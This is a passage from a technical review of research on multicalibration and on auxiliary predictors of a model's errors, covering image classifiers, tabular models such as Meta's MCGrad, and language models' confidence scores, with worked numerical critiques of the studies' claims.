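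Recalibration would remove this advantage by changing 0.95 to 0.9 and 0.85 to 0.7, without changing the order. A developer who wants to learn anything about ranking from an advantage should therefore recalibrate first, with a strictly increasing correction. If the confidence is then perfectly calibrated, any remaining advantage means the model has a ranking error at some coverage, though not necessarily at the one the developer cares about.

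For example, take four groups of equal size. Two have a confidence of 0.9 and accuracies of 0.95 and 0.85, and the other two have a confidence of 0.6 and accuracies of 0.65 and 0.55. This model is calibrated, and the best loss predictor has an advantage of 0.0025. At half coverage the model answers the first two groups, which is the best choice, so its ranking error is zero. At 25% coverage it chooses at random between those two groups, so its accuracy is on average 0.05 lower than the best choice would give.

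A model can also be far from the oracle when there is no advantage, contrary to what Rabanser and Papernot say. The earlier model that predicts fair coin tosses with a confidence of 0.5 has no ranking error either, but it is right only half the time at every coverage, while the oracle is always right at any coverage up to one half.

### Experiments with image classifiers

Rabanser and Papernot tested the connection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars, which contains photographs of 196 kinds of car. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on 80% of the training images and kept the rest for the loss predictor. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they fitted this predictor, a small network, to predict the classifier's 0-1 loss from the classifier's last hidden layer, and measured the advantage on test images.

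They compared four sources of confidence:

- the largest softmax probability, which is the network's ordinary confidence
- the same probability after temperature scaling
- self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples during training and adds a class for withholding an answer
- the average output of an ensemble of five networks

The plots show how much the advantage changed after the first epoch. On CIFAR-10 it stayed near its starting value for all four. The table covers the other two datasets. It also includes figures from Rabanser's thesis for the gap between each method and the oracle, averaged over all coverages.

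| Method | CIFAR-100: change in advantage | CIFAR-100: gap | StanfordCars: change in advantage | StanfordCars: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Large rise | 0.033 | Large rise | 0.030 |
| Temperature scaling | Large rise | 0.033 | Large rise | 0.029 |
| Self-adaptive training | Near zero | 0.028 | Some rise | 0.026 |
| Ensemble | Near zero | 0.026 | Near zero | 0.022 |

(For self-adaptive training on StanfordCars, the thesis prints a gap of 0.26, evidently a slip for 0.026.)

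Rabanser and Papernot write that these results match their theory perfectly, and that the size of the advantage gives the remaining ranking error precisely. The plots cannot support this, because they show only how the advantage changed after the first epoch. If a loss predictor had an advantage of 0.03 after the first epoch and 0.03 at the end, the plot would show zero. A rise from −0.02 to 0 would appear as 0.02, although the final loss predictor would be no better than the self-estimate.

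A rise can also come from growing overconfidence, which need not change the order of the answers. Temperature scaling should remove much of this overconfidence, so the curve for temperature-scaled confidence is more informative than the curve for ordinary softmax confidence. But temperature scaling worked poorly for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, reducing the calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.045. An average error of 0.045 implies an average squared error of at least 0.002, and a loss predictor could gain that much just by correcting the confidence at each confidence level.

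The pattern across methods still fits the idea that self-adaptive training and ensembles order their answers better. Within each dataset, the methods with the smallest rise in advantage also have the smallest gaps. But this relationship doesn't hold between datasets. Rabanser and Papernot report that there was even more to gain from loss prediction on StanfordCars than on CIFAR-100, yet the gaps on StanfordCars are slightly smaller. The gap is an imperfect measure of ranking error because it partly reflects chance and depends on the classifier's overall accuracy, which ensembles and new training methods can change. Elsewhere in the thesis, Rabanser warns against comparing how well different methods order their answers without adjusting for accuracy.

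A more direct test would use the loss predictor to choose which answers to withhold, and compare the resulting accuracy with that of the original order at the same coverage. Lee ran comparisons of this kind on models that fill in missing facts in databases. Separate models estimated the chance that each answer was wrong, either with or without counts of how often the entities involved had appeared in the same roles in the training data. In a set of 18 comparisons, adding the counts always improved both the Brier score and the error rate averaged over all coverages. But in two of them, both involving ensembles, the error rate at half coverage rose by 0.04 and 0.07 percentage points. These changes are tiny, but a developer whose model will answer a fixed share of inputs should measure accuracy at that share.

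## How much do auxiliary predictors gain on trained classifiers?

The gain depends mostly on how poor the classifier's original probabilities were. On small tables of customer records, loss predictors clearly improved on the self-estimates of naive Bayes classifiers and support vector machines, but hardly at all on those of neural networks. Results from much larger datasets are more encouraging, though most come from the company that developed the method.

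### Testing for an advantage

A simple test suggested by the theory is to fit a loss predictor to some of the base model's losses on held-out data and check whether it predicts the rest better than the self-estimate does. A smaller advantage takes more test data to detect.

In the running example of groups A and B, the self-estimate is always 0.2, and the best loss predictor returns 0.1 on A and 0.3 on B. The gain on a single question is the self-estimate's squared error minus the loss predictor's.

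| Answer | Share of questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A, right | 45% | 0.03 |
| A, wrong | 5% | −0.17 |
| B, right | 35% | −0.05 |
| B, wrong | 15% | 0.15 |

The average gain is the advantage, 0.01. The average squared gain is 0.0061, so the variance is 0.0061 − 0.01² = 0.006 and the standard deviation is 0.0775. With n test questions, the standard error is 0.0775/√n. The advantage is two standard errors when

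n = (2 × 0.0775/0.01)² = 240.

Even with 240 questions, the measured advantage would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. It would take about 480 questions to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold. If the loss predictor learned each group's error rate from only 15 answers, estimation noise would reduce its advantage by 0.01 on average, enough to eliminate it.

Detecting miscalibration takes far more data when it affects only a small group. Suppose the confidence is 0.8 and the accuracy 0.7 on 1% of inputs, and the confidence matches the accuracy everywhere else. The best possible advantage is then 0.0001, and it takes about 34,000 test cases for that advantage to reach two standard errors, because only 340 of them fall in the group. A developer who already suspected this group could test it directly with about 340 labelled members.

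### Scoring the worst group

Researchers usually compare the advantage with a separate measure of multicalibration error, such as the highest calibration error among a list of groups. The result depends on how they measure calibration within a group. The earlier model predicts 0.49 for cases where the outcome never happens and 0.51 for equally many cases where it always does. Its expected calibration error is 0.49 if a bin boundary lies at 0.5, but zero if one bin runs from 0.45 to 0.55, because the errors cancel.

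Smoothed calibration error replaces fixed bins with a weighted average of the errors at nearby predictions, where closer ones count more, and then averages the absolute value of the result over all predictions. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice between binned and smoothed error can affect which method looks best. For a decision tree on medical survey data, one correction reduced the worst group's binned error from 0.261 to 0.156, but its smoothed error only from 0.166 to 0.155. On datasets of more than 100,000 examples, the same model nearly always scored best on both measures.

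Smoothing does not solve the problem of noise in small groups. If 20 groups of 100 answers all have a confidence and true accuracy of 0.8, the measured accuracy in each will typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.04. The largest of the 20 differences will be about 0.085, so a perfectly multicalibrated model can appear to have a badly calibrated group.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure that uses no bins and adjusts for this noise. For each group, they sort the inputs by prediction and keep a running total of outcome minus prediction, divided by the size of the group. The highest value of this total minus the lowest is the group's error, D. It equals the largest total bias over any range of predictions, so nobody has to choose the ranges in advance. They then compute

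max over groups of D × σ₀/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation that chance would produce in the group's average if its predictions were calibrated, and σ₀ is the same quantity for the whole population.

If predictions are distributed similarly in every group, the factor σ₀/σ is the square root of the group's share of the data. In the running example of 1,000 questions, group A's gap of 0.1 counts as 0.071, well above the 0.02 or so that chance alone contributes for a calibrated group of any size. Without the factor, a calibrated group of just ten questions would typically score close to 0.2 and hide A's gap. However, the factor also reduces a gap of 0.1 in a group with 1% of the data to only 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

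Guy and colleagues also generate groups automatically. They pick an attribute at random, split the data at its median, keep one side, and repeat until few members remain. Every subset along the way becomes a group.

### Loss predictors on customer records

Gollakota and colleagues tested their theory on Credit Default, which contains records of credit-card customers, and Bank Marketing, where the task is to predict who will open a term deposit. They measured multicalibration error as the highest smoothed calibration error among groups defined by combinations of features such as occupation, education and gender, using 13 groups for Credit Default and 15 for Bank Marketing.

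The six types of trained base model were naive Bayes, support vector machines, decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks. For each, four loss predictors were fitted to the model's squared loss: a decision tree, boosted trees, support vector regression and a neural network with three hidden layers. All four took the customer's features and the base model's prediction as inputs.

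In their plots, every loss predictor had a larger advantage for base models with a higher worst-group error. They then measured the advantage within each group, using only the neural-network loss predictor. For naive Bayes, support vector machines and decision trees, the advantage was larger in groups with a higher calibration error. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, it was negligible even within groups.

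These results show that ordinary regression software can find calibration errors in a realistic amount of data, which the theorem does not guarantee. They don't show that the loss predictors found errors specific to subgroups. A naive Bayes classifier tends to be miscalibrated across the whole population, which raises the error in almost every group and lets a loss predictor gain without identifying any subgroup. Hansen and colleagues report an overall calibration error of 0.277 for naive Bayes on the medical survey, so a predictor of its 0-1 loss could gain at least 0.277², or about 0.077, from the model's prediction alone. For the neural network, whose calibration error was 0.022, that minimum gain is about 0.0005.

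With only six types of model, this difference in overall calibration could produce most of the correlation. The comparison within groups has the same weakness, because a model that is overconfident everywhere can be more overconfident in some groups than in others. If Gollakota and colleagues had recalibrated each base model before fitting the loss predictors, any remaining advantage would have been better evidence of subgroup errors. The negligible advantages could mean either that the models were nearly multicalibrated or that the remaining errors were too small for the loss predictors to learn from this much data.

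### Where ordinary training is enough

Gollakota and colleagues took their datasets, groups and model settings from Hansen and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent. Hansen and colleagues tested whether a correction designed for multicalibration improves on ordinary training. They used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They tried the original patching procedure, a newer family of algorithms based on two-player games, and ordinary recalibration. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times.

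They took any labelled examples used for a correction out of the base model's training set, and the share they held back ranged from 5% to 100% on tabular data. For each method, they report the settings with the lowest worst-group error on validation data.

The table gives the worst group's smoothed calibration error on test data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), a survey of medical spending.

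| Base model | No correction | Patching | Game-based | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

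Neither multicalibration method significantly improved the first three models, which improved by at most 0.01 on Credit Default, Bank Marketing and a census income dataset. The other three types improved by 0.05 or more on most datasets, but isotonic regression, which ignores the groups, often improved them nearly as much.

Patching gives identical results for all six models on MEPS, including an accuracy of 83.5%. This would happen if the selected setting held back all the training data for the correction and left none for the base model. About 17% of cases in MEPS are positive, so always predicting "no" is right about 83% of the time. The apparent improvement for naive Bayes therefore probably came from discarding the classifier, which had an accuracy of 71%.

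Sampling noise may also explain much of the roughly 0.08 that remains for the good models, because Hansen and colleagues allowed groups as small as 0.5% of the data. In MEPS, that is about 55 people, and fewer in the test set.

The main exception on tabular data was HMDA, a dataset of US mortgage applications, where multicalibration reduced the worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. Hansen and colleagues suggest that these models were less well calibrated because the task was harder. For neural networks, the worst-group error was lowest when 40% of the training data went to the correction, but accuracy was highest with 10%, about two percentage points above its level with 40%. Reusing the training data for the correction did not reliably avoid this trade-off. On Credit Default, it made the worst-group error of many models 0.05 to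 0.1 higher than holding data back did.

Larger models of text and images had more room for improvement. Patching reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, from 0.07 to 0.02 for an image model that looked for tumours in tissue slides, and from 0.09 to about 0.05 for a network that classified product reviews. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six, and on a dataset of online comments its error was lower than patching's (0.032 versus 0.043).

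Hansen and colleagues conclude that ordinary training makes models more multicalibrated than researchers have generally thought. Błasiok and colleagues had predicted a similar result for large networks, but their proof assumes idealised training.

For neural networks, Hansen and colleagues put the possible improvement at only about 0.02 to 0.03. A gap of 0.03 on every input would give a loss predictor an advantage of 0.0009. With accuracy near 80%, this advantage would need about 2,800 test cases to reach two standard errors, or about 28,000 if the gap affected only a tenth of the inputs. Credit Default has 30,000 records in total, so the experiments by Gollakota and colleagues could easily have missed an advantage this small.

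### Feeding the prediction back in

MCGrad, developed at Meta, corrects a model's predictions without needing a list of groups. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which are sums of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. The base model's prediction is an extra input feature. For example, a tree can split on a customer's age and then on the prediction, and correct only predictions above 0.7 for young customers.

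The procedure in *MCGrad* works as follows.

1. Set aside part of the labelled data for validation.
2. Fit boosted trees that correct the current prediction, using the input features and that prediction.
3. Multiply the corrected output, before converting it to a probability, by a single fitted number, which is usually close to 1.
4. Repeat with the new prediction as the feature, until the log loss on the validation data stops falling.
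5. Refit on all the data, using the best number of rounds.

The method needs several rounds for the same reason patching does. Each correction changes the predictions, and regions defined by the new predictions may still contain errors. If the first round raises the validation loss, the method leaves the base model unchanged. Another safeguard prevents a tree from isolating a few inputs that have very low predictions and all happen to be negative, and then pushing their probabilities to zero.

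Meta's researchers tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets with logistic regression as the base model. They automatically generated a large set of groups and measured the worst group's bin-free calibration error in standard errors. MCGrad reduced this error by 56% on average, compared with 12% for Jin and colleagues' boosted trees, 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for patching. On a short list of known groups, MCGrad's average reduction was 54%, close to the 51% of Jin and colleagues' method. Patching achieved 36% and isotonic regression 16%. MCGrad received only the features that define these groups, whereas patching and Jin and colleagues' method received the groups themselves.

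The production results are more relevant to well-trained classifiers. Meta applied MCGrad to 27 models serving live traffic on one of its platforms. All were boosted trees that had already undergone Platt scaling. In randomised comparisons, the MCGrad version did significantly better on 24 of the 27, and Meta adopted it for those 24.

Platt scaling keeps predictions in the same order, so it cannot change how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. MCGrad improved a standard measure of this ranking on 24 of the 27 models and left it about the same on the other three, so it must have used information in the input that the existing predictions did not reflect.

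The researchers give Brier scores for three of the models. For yes-or-no outcomes, the drop in Brier score equals the advantage of a loss predictor that uses MCGrad's corrected probability to estimate the original answer's loss.

| Model | Brier score with Platt scaling | Brier score with MCGrad | Implied advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| #2 | 0.0117 | 0.0116 | 0.00005 |
| #3 | 0.0642 | 0.0632 | 0.0010 |
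| #4 | 0.0394 | 0.0365 | 0.0029 |

(The first advantage comes from the stated reduction of 0.45%, because the rounded scores are too coarse.)

The largest of these is less than a third of the 0.01 in the running example. The outcomes these models predict appear to be rare, which leaves little squared error to remove. On model #2, the ranking measure rose by 33% although the Brier score barely changed.

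On a second platform, MCGrad lowered the log loss of 88.7% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 1.4%. This comparison is less informative because the baseline was the model without recalibration, so some of the gain may come from correcting an overall bias. In the tenth of models with the worst results, log loss stayed the same or rose slightly. The researchers examined a sample of the models that got worse and attributed the decline mostly to engineers' mistakes in specifying the training and test data.

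Meta's own employees ran and reported these tests, on models and data that outsiders cannot examine. The code is open, so others can check the results on public benchmarks.

### When the boosting guarantees multicalibration

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analysed an idealised version of this kind of boosting. It stops when no available update would lower the squared loss by more than a small amount α. They proved that its guarantee depends on what the updates can express.

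- If an update can add a multiple of any function b(x) to the prediction, the result is multiaccurate.
- If it can also restrict that change to inputs whose current prediction lies in a given interval, the result is multicalibrated after a final rounding.
- If it can restrict the change by the value of b(x) as well, the result is level-set multicalibrated after rounding.

They show why the intervals matter with an example in which an input x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome has a probability of 0.4 when x is below 0.5 and 0.6 when x is above it. If every update must be a straight line in x, further rounds add nothing to the first, because a sum of straight lines is a straight line. The best line, 0.35 + 0.3x, has a calibration error of about 0.04. They give a steeper line, 0.2 + 0.6x, but this mistake does not affect the conclusion. An update restricted to predictions between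 0.4 and 0.5 would remove part of the error.

Decision trees can make such updates because they can split on the prediction. MCGrad's default trees have at most five leaves, so at most four splits. Isolating an interval of predictions takes up to two of these, which leaves two to identify the group. A sum of many trees can express more, but it is not guaranteed to include every correction for a group defined by, say, four attributes.

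The final rounding is also necessary. Suppose the true probability alternates between x + 0.1 and x − 0.1 across thousands of very narrow strips. Boosting with straight lines and intervals will settle close to x, so almost every exact predicted value will be off by about 0.1. Rounding gives neighbouring strips the same prediction, so their errors cancel. MCGrad does not round its output, so the theorem would apply only to a rounded copy.

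How strict the stopping rule must be also depends on the updates. To get a multicalibration error of at most 0.1 on a collection of groups when rounding to 20 levels, α must be about 0.000006 if each update acts on one interval. If an update can raise some intervals and lower others at the same time, 0.0025 is enough. MCGrad's stopping rule is based on the validation loss and does not correspond to either value.

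In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Meta's researchers prove that the lowest training error reached in T rounds falls at least as fast as 1/√T, if each round fits its trees nearly optimally. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. On new data, their bound for log loss is of order (p/n)^(1/6), where n is the number of examples and p is the number of different trees the method can choose from. Even with a million examples per possible tree, that is 0.1 before constants and logarithmic factors. The result also assumes that a tree's output changes gradually with the prediction, but the output of ordinary trees jumps at each split. Their experiments confirm the need for early stopping on held-out data.

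### Why the results differ

*MCGrad* states that its results contradict Hansen and colleagues' observations that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce predictive performance. On the smallest datasets, the studies' results mostly agree. MCGrad reduced the worst-group error by only 2.8% on MEPS and 4% on Credit Default. Its largest reduction, 93%, was on a census dataset of 3.2 million people. With more data, a correction can learn to fix smaller errors in smaller groups without overfitting.

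The contrast looks larger than it is because the results are in different units. Hansen and colleagues report errors as probabilities, while MCGrad's benchmark reports them in standard errors, which shrink as the sample grows. If predictions are near 0.5, a gap of 0.01 is 0.2 standard errors in a group of 100 people but 10 in a group of 250,000. Removing the gap in the larger group would look like a major improvement on MCGrad's scale but a negligible one as a probability.

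Logistic regression also leaves more room for improvement on a large dataset than a stronger model would because, unlike boosted trees, it cannot represent most interactions between features. MCGrad reduced the average log loss on the public datasets by about 10%, which suggests that it was acting as a better classifier as well as a correction. In the theory the two are equivalent, since any pattern that lowers the squared loss is a multicalibration failure for a class that contains it. But a developer could have obtained much of that gain by training boosted trees from the start. Hansen and colleagues' design accounts for this alternative by treating the correction's data as data that could have trained the base model. The MCGrad benchmark does not account for it, because it gives every method the same base model.

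The results for the 27 production models are harder to explain in this way, because those models were already boosted trees with recalibrated outputs. They are the best evidence that a trained classifier can leave errors that a second model can predict from the input. Three Brier scores are too few to estimate how large those errors usually are. Researchers could run an independent test by training well-tuned boosted trees on one of the large census datasets, recalibrating them, and measuring a loss predictor's advantage on fresh data. They should also retrain the base model with the loss predictor's data included, to see whether the advantage remains.

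## Do language models leave room for a better predictor of their errors?

Researchers have repeatedly trained predictors that estimate a language model's errors better than the model's own confidence does. Most of the gain usually comes from correcting overconfidence, which recalibration can do without a second model. The remaining gain depends on which of the model's several confidence scores is used as the baseline, because some contain almost no information about which answers are right.

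### Which confidence is the model's own?

A spam filter has one obvious confidence, the probability of the label it chooses. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers obtain a confidence from such a model in several ways:

- Token probability. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, researchers average over the tokens.
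- Stated confidence. The model writes down a percentage when asked for one.
- Sample agreement. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), this is the share of three extra answers, drawn with some randomness, that match the original one.
- Self-evaluation. In a separate call, the model receives a question and a proposed answer and has to reply "True" or "False". The score is the probability of "True" divided by the total probability of both words.

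A judge's score works like self-evaluation but comes from a different model, so it is an outside prediction of the answering model's errors and not that model's own confidence.

Researchers often use the name P(True) for a model's evaluation of its own answer, but the P(True) prompt in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) contains no proposed answer. It asks whether the model can answer the question correctly, so the score can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question. Token probabilities have a different weakness when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once the reasoning has named option C, the probability of the letter C at the end is strongly biased.

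The theorem of Gollakota and colleagues holds for any score s(x), but the size of the error predictor's advantage can depend heavily on which score we choose. Suppose a model gets 75% of its answers right and always states a confidence of 0.95, which gives a Brier score of 0.2275. Its sample agreement has a Brier score of 0.16, and a trained error predictor reaches 0.15. The predictor's advantage is 0.0775 over the stated confidence but only 0.01 over sample agreement. Lowering the stated confidence to 0.75 would by itself reduce its Brier score by 0.04.

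### Overconfidence and difficulty

Michael and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of stated confidence and registered their analysis plan in advance. They tested 11 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. A loss predictor could therefore gain about 0.09², or 0.008, just by raising every estimated error rate by nine points.

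Whether models were overconfident or underconfident depended on the difficulty of the questions. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%, but mostly underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension. Recalibration cannot remove both errors when they occur at the same stated confidence.

One of the question sets, LifeEval, is unusual because the true probabilities are known. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and guesses the age at death. It then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

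Correcting these two averages would lower the squared error by about 0.061 on the hardest version and 0.013 on the easiest. Recalibration could achieve part of this reduction, because stated confidence fell as the task got harder, though not by enough. Michael and colleagues note that people show the same pattern, and that it arises whenever confidence is a noisy signal that responds to difficulty less than accuracy does.

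The five models sold as reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the other six. Their expected calibration error averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others, and their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability, compared with 0.48. The study included some of the leading commercial models of 2025, but it did not train an error predictor for any of them. It therefore shows that the models' stated confidence had errors to correct, but not how much a predictor would gain after recalibration.

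### Groups of prompts

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, were the first to multicalibrate language models' confidence scores over groups of prompts. Prompts don't come with attributes such as age, as customer records do, so the researchers had to construct the groups. One method was to cluster the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The other was to ask a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics.

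Their main experiments started from the self-evaluation scores of four small open models on six question-answering datasets. Averaged over the datasets, the squared error was 0.337 for the raw scores, 0.215 after histogram binning, which uses no groups, and 0.212 with their best group method. Histogram binning alone therefore achieved about 98% of the best group method's improvement.

A method close to the original patching procedure did worse than histogram binning on all six datasets, because it overfitted small subsets of the data. The better method corrects all predictions above or below a cutoff at once, so each correction uses more examples, and it stops when the error on held-out data stops falling.

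On ethics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, most of the gain in calibration also came from correcting a general bias. Using groups reduced the average squared calibration error from 0.178 for the raw scores to 0.019, compared with 0.070 for histogram binning, but a two-parameter curve fitted without groups reached 0.021. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees apply only to prompts like those in the calibration data.

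### Groups based on written reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues kept the topic groups and added groups based on the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. For the starting score, the model evaluated its own final answer in a separate call that included the question but not the reasoning.

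A larger model, Gemma4-31B, read each piece of reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the text expressed uncertainty, treated two answers as plausible or retracted an earlier claim. Each question defined one group. A patching procedure then corrected the scores on separate calibration data, and Fedorova and colleagues measured the Brier score on roughly 3,000 to 4,000 new answers per benchmark. The table also includes the Brier score of a constant guess equal to the model's accuracy.

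| Benchmark | Accuracy | Constant guess | Raw score | Recalibrated without groups | Topic groups | Topic and reasoning groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.3% | 0.139 | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 0.112 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.4% | 0.186 | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 62.0% | 0.236 | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.185 | 0.163 |
| PopQA | 21.1% | 0.166 | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.114 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% (on PopQA) and 15.0% (on MMLU-Pro). The absolute reductions ranged from 0.005 to 0.025.

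The raw score was worse than the constant guess on every benchmark. Recalibration without groups produced 65% to 86% of the total improvement. On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the recalibrated score was barely better than the constant guess, so the original score contained almost no information about which answers were right. A predictor could beat such a weak score without using any information that a better confidence score, such as sample agreement, lacks.

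The gains from topic groups come from mixed groups, since the scoring call already included the question, which shows the topic. The reasoning groups add information that the scoring call did not include. In the earlier computer-security example from this experiment, answers with confidence near 76% were correct 50.0% or 90.6% of the time, depending on the reasoning. Correcting the confidence in both sets would lower the squared error on those answers by about 0.038, although sampling noise in such small sets probably accounts for about 0.004 of that.

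Adding groups does not always help, because patching makes the largest available correction first. Fedorova and colleagues construct an example with three equally common inputs. Their true probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.6, and the initial predictions are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. With one group, containing the first two inputs, patching changes the predictions to 1, 0 and 0.2, leaving an avoidable squared error of 0.053. If we add a group containing all three inputs, the largest correction raises the first and third predictions together to 0.8, the same as the second. The errors then mostly cancel within both groups, so the procedure stops at its loose tolerance of 0.2, leaving an avoidable squared error of 0.24.

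Part of the gain from the reasoning groups depended on the larger model that labelled them. When Qwen3-8B labelled its own reasoning, the reductions were 5% to 9%. Fedorova and colleagues also tried groups based on simple text measurements, such as the length of the reasoning and how often it contained phrases like "perhaps", "however" and "I think". Added to the topic groups, these groups gave about 60% of the original gain on three benchmarks and about 20% on PopQA.

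*Trace Length Is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, by Devic and others, proposes length alone as a measure of uncertainty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also treats length as a basic predictor, because longer solutions are wrong more often. Length is easy to measure, so an error predictor that uses a model's internal computations should at least beat a baseline that includes it. Fedorova and colleagues combine length with word counts in their text measurements, so their results don't show how much length contributes on its own.

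They also fitted the corrections on one benchmark and applied them unchanged to another, for all 12 pairs. The corrected score beat the raw score in 11 pairs, but the raw score is so poor that it is easy to beat. In a harder test, the transferred correction beat ordinary recalibration fitted on the new benchmark itself in six pairs, which are all those among MMLU, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA. For example, corrections fitted on MMLU-Pro gave a Brier score of 0.176 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.209 for recalibration fitted on TriviaQA.

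All six pairs involving PopQA fail this test. Corrections fitted on MMLU gave a score of 0.259 on PopQA, compared with 0.148 for PopQA's own recalibration. Qwen3-8B gets most MMLU questions right and most PopQA questions wrong, so a correction learned on one starts from the wrong overall accuracy on the other. In 11 of the 12 pairs, corrections that used only the reasoning groups transferred better than those that also used topics. This is plausible because hedging looks much the same in any subject. The main experiments used only this 8-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether a frontier model's written reasoning is equally informative.

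### Regions that nobody defined in advance

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar search for errors without a list of groups. For each question, they take the hidden state, a long list of numbers that the language model computes in its last layer. They train a small network to rearrange these hidden states so that questions with similar errors in confidence end up close together. To estimate the error on a new question, they average r − s over nearby training questions, giving closer ones more weight.

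The training objective rewards large average errors within a neighbourhood, whether positive or negative. If a neighbourhood mixes overconfident and underconfident answers, their errors cancel and add nothing to the objective, so the network learns to separate them. A penalty prevents neighbourhoods from becoming so small that each average repeats a single outcome. The researchers add the estimated error to the confidence and choose the remaining settings using the Brier score of this corrected confidence on validation data. The corrected confidence is therefore a loss predictor that uses the model's internal representation.

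Of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, 18 had a region whose calibration error exceeded the overall figure by at least 0.06. Thirteen of the 18 were on MMLU or on a dataset where the model predicts which of two responses people preferred. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, the regions mixed questions from different subjects, so grouping questions by topic might have missed them.

Searching for the worst region can exaggerate the problem, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar repeated the search on six combinations with shuffled training labels. The gaps ranged from 0.049 to 0.135 with the real labels and from 0 to 0.063 with the shuffled ones. Qwen3-8B on the preference data had the largest gap in both cases.

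Shuffling the labels still leaves a pattern, because confidence is then too high on inputs where the model is confident and too low where it isn't. The search may therefore have sorted the inputs by confidence. Some gaps near the 0.06 threshold may reflect the search itself or ordinary miscalibration, but the largest are well above those found with shuffled labels. Runs with different random starting points also found similar regions.

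Averaged over the 12 models, the local correction reduced calibration error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without making the rest worse. The results are in smoothed calibration error, which does not give the advantage directly, but we can estimate a minimum for the possible gain. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, the worst region contained 41% of the questions and had a calibration error of at least 0.124. Correcting it would lower the squared error by at least 0.41 × 0.124², or about 0.006. Recalibration might achieve some of that, but the local correction improved most on isotonic regression where the estimated errors varied most between inputs, as we would expect if mixed groups were the main cause.

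The method of training the predictor also matters. In simulations with known errors, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared their local averages with a network trained to predict r − s directly. When overconfidence and underconfidence alternated rapidly across the inputs, local averaging recovered the pattern, but even a large network did not.

All of the models were open, and the largest had 14 billion parameters. Larger models did not consistently have larger gaps. On the preference data, the gap grew steadily with size for Qwen3, but for the Ministral family it was 0.060, 0.003 and 0.118 from the smallest model to the largest. Each correction was tested on the benchmark it came from, so we don't know whether it would help on a new task.

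Language is one group that developers could easily check. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured token probabilities on a translated version of MMLU. The calibration error of LLaMA3 was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other 14 languages. The gap was much smaller for Qwen3, whose training data covered more languages, and Olmo3 was about equally bad in English and elsewhere. (The study's Brier scores are too low to fit these calibration errors, probably because they average over all answer options, so we can't use them to calculate an advantage.)

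Zhou and colleagues also computed answer probabilities from earlier layers of each network. For most languages other than English, a layer shortly before the last gave better-calibrated confidence in the model's final answer. The model therefore already contained better information than its last layer provided, although recalibrating confidence separately for each language might achieve much of the same improvement.

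Such differences have practical effects. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, simulated a system that sends a small model's least confident answers to a larger model. The share of questions it sent on differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. On a difficult knowledge test, low confidence was almost useless for finding errors that the larger model could correct. The study covered only models with up to 4 billion parameters and did not train an error predictor.

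### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum, that predicts something from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. If a probe estimates the probability that an answer is correct, 1 minus its output predicts the loss. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* compares probes with the language model's own scores after recalibrating those scores with isotonic regression. It uses the same data splits for all methods, so recalibration alone cannot explain a probe's lead.

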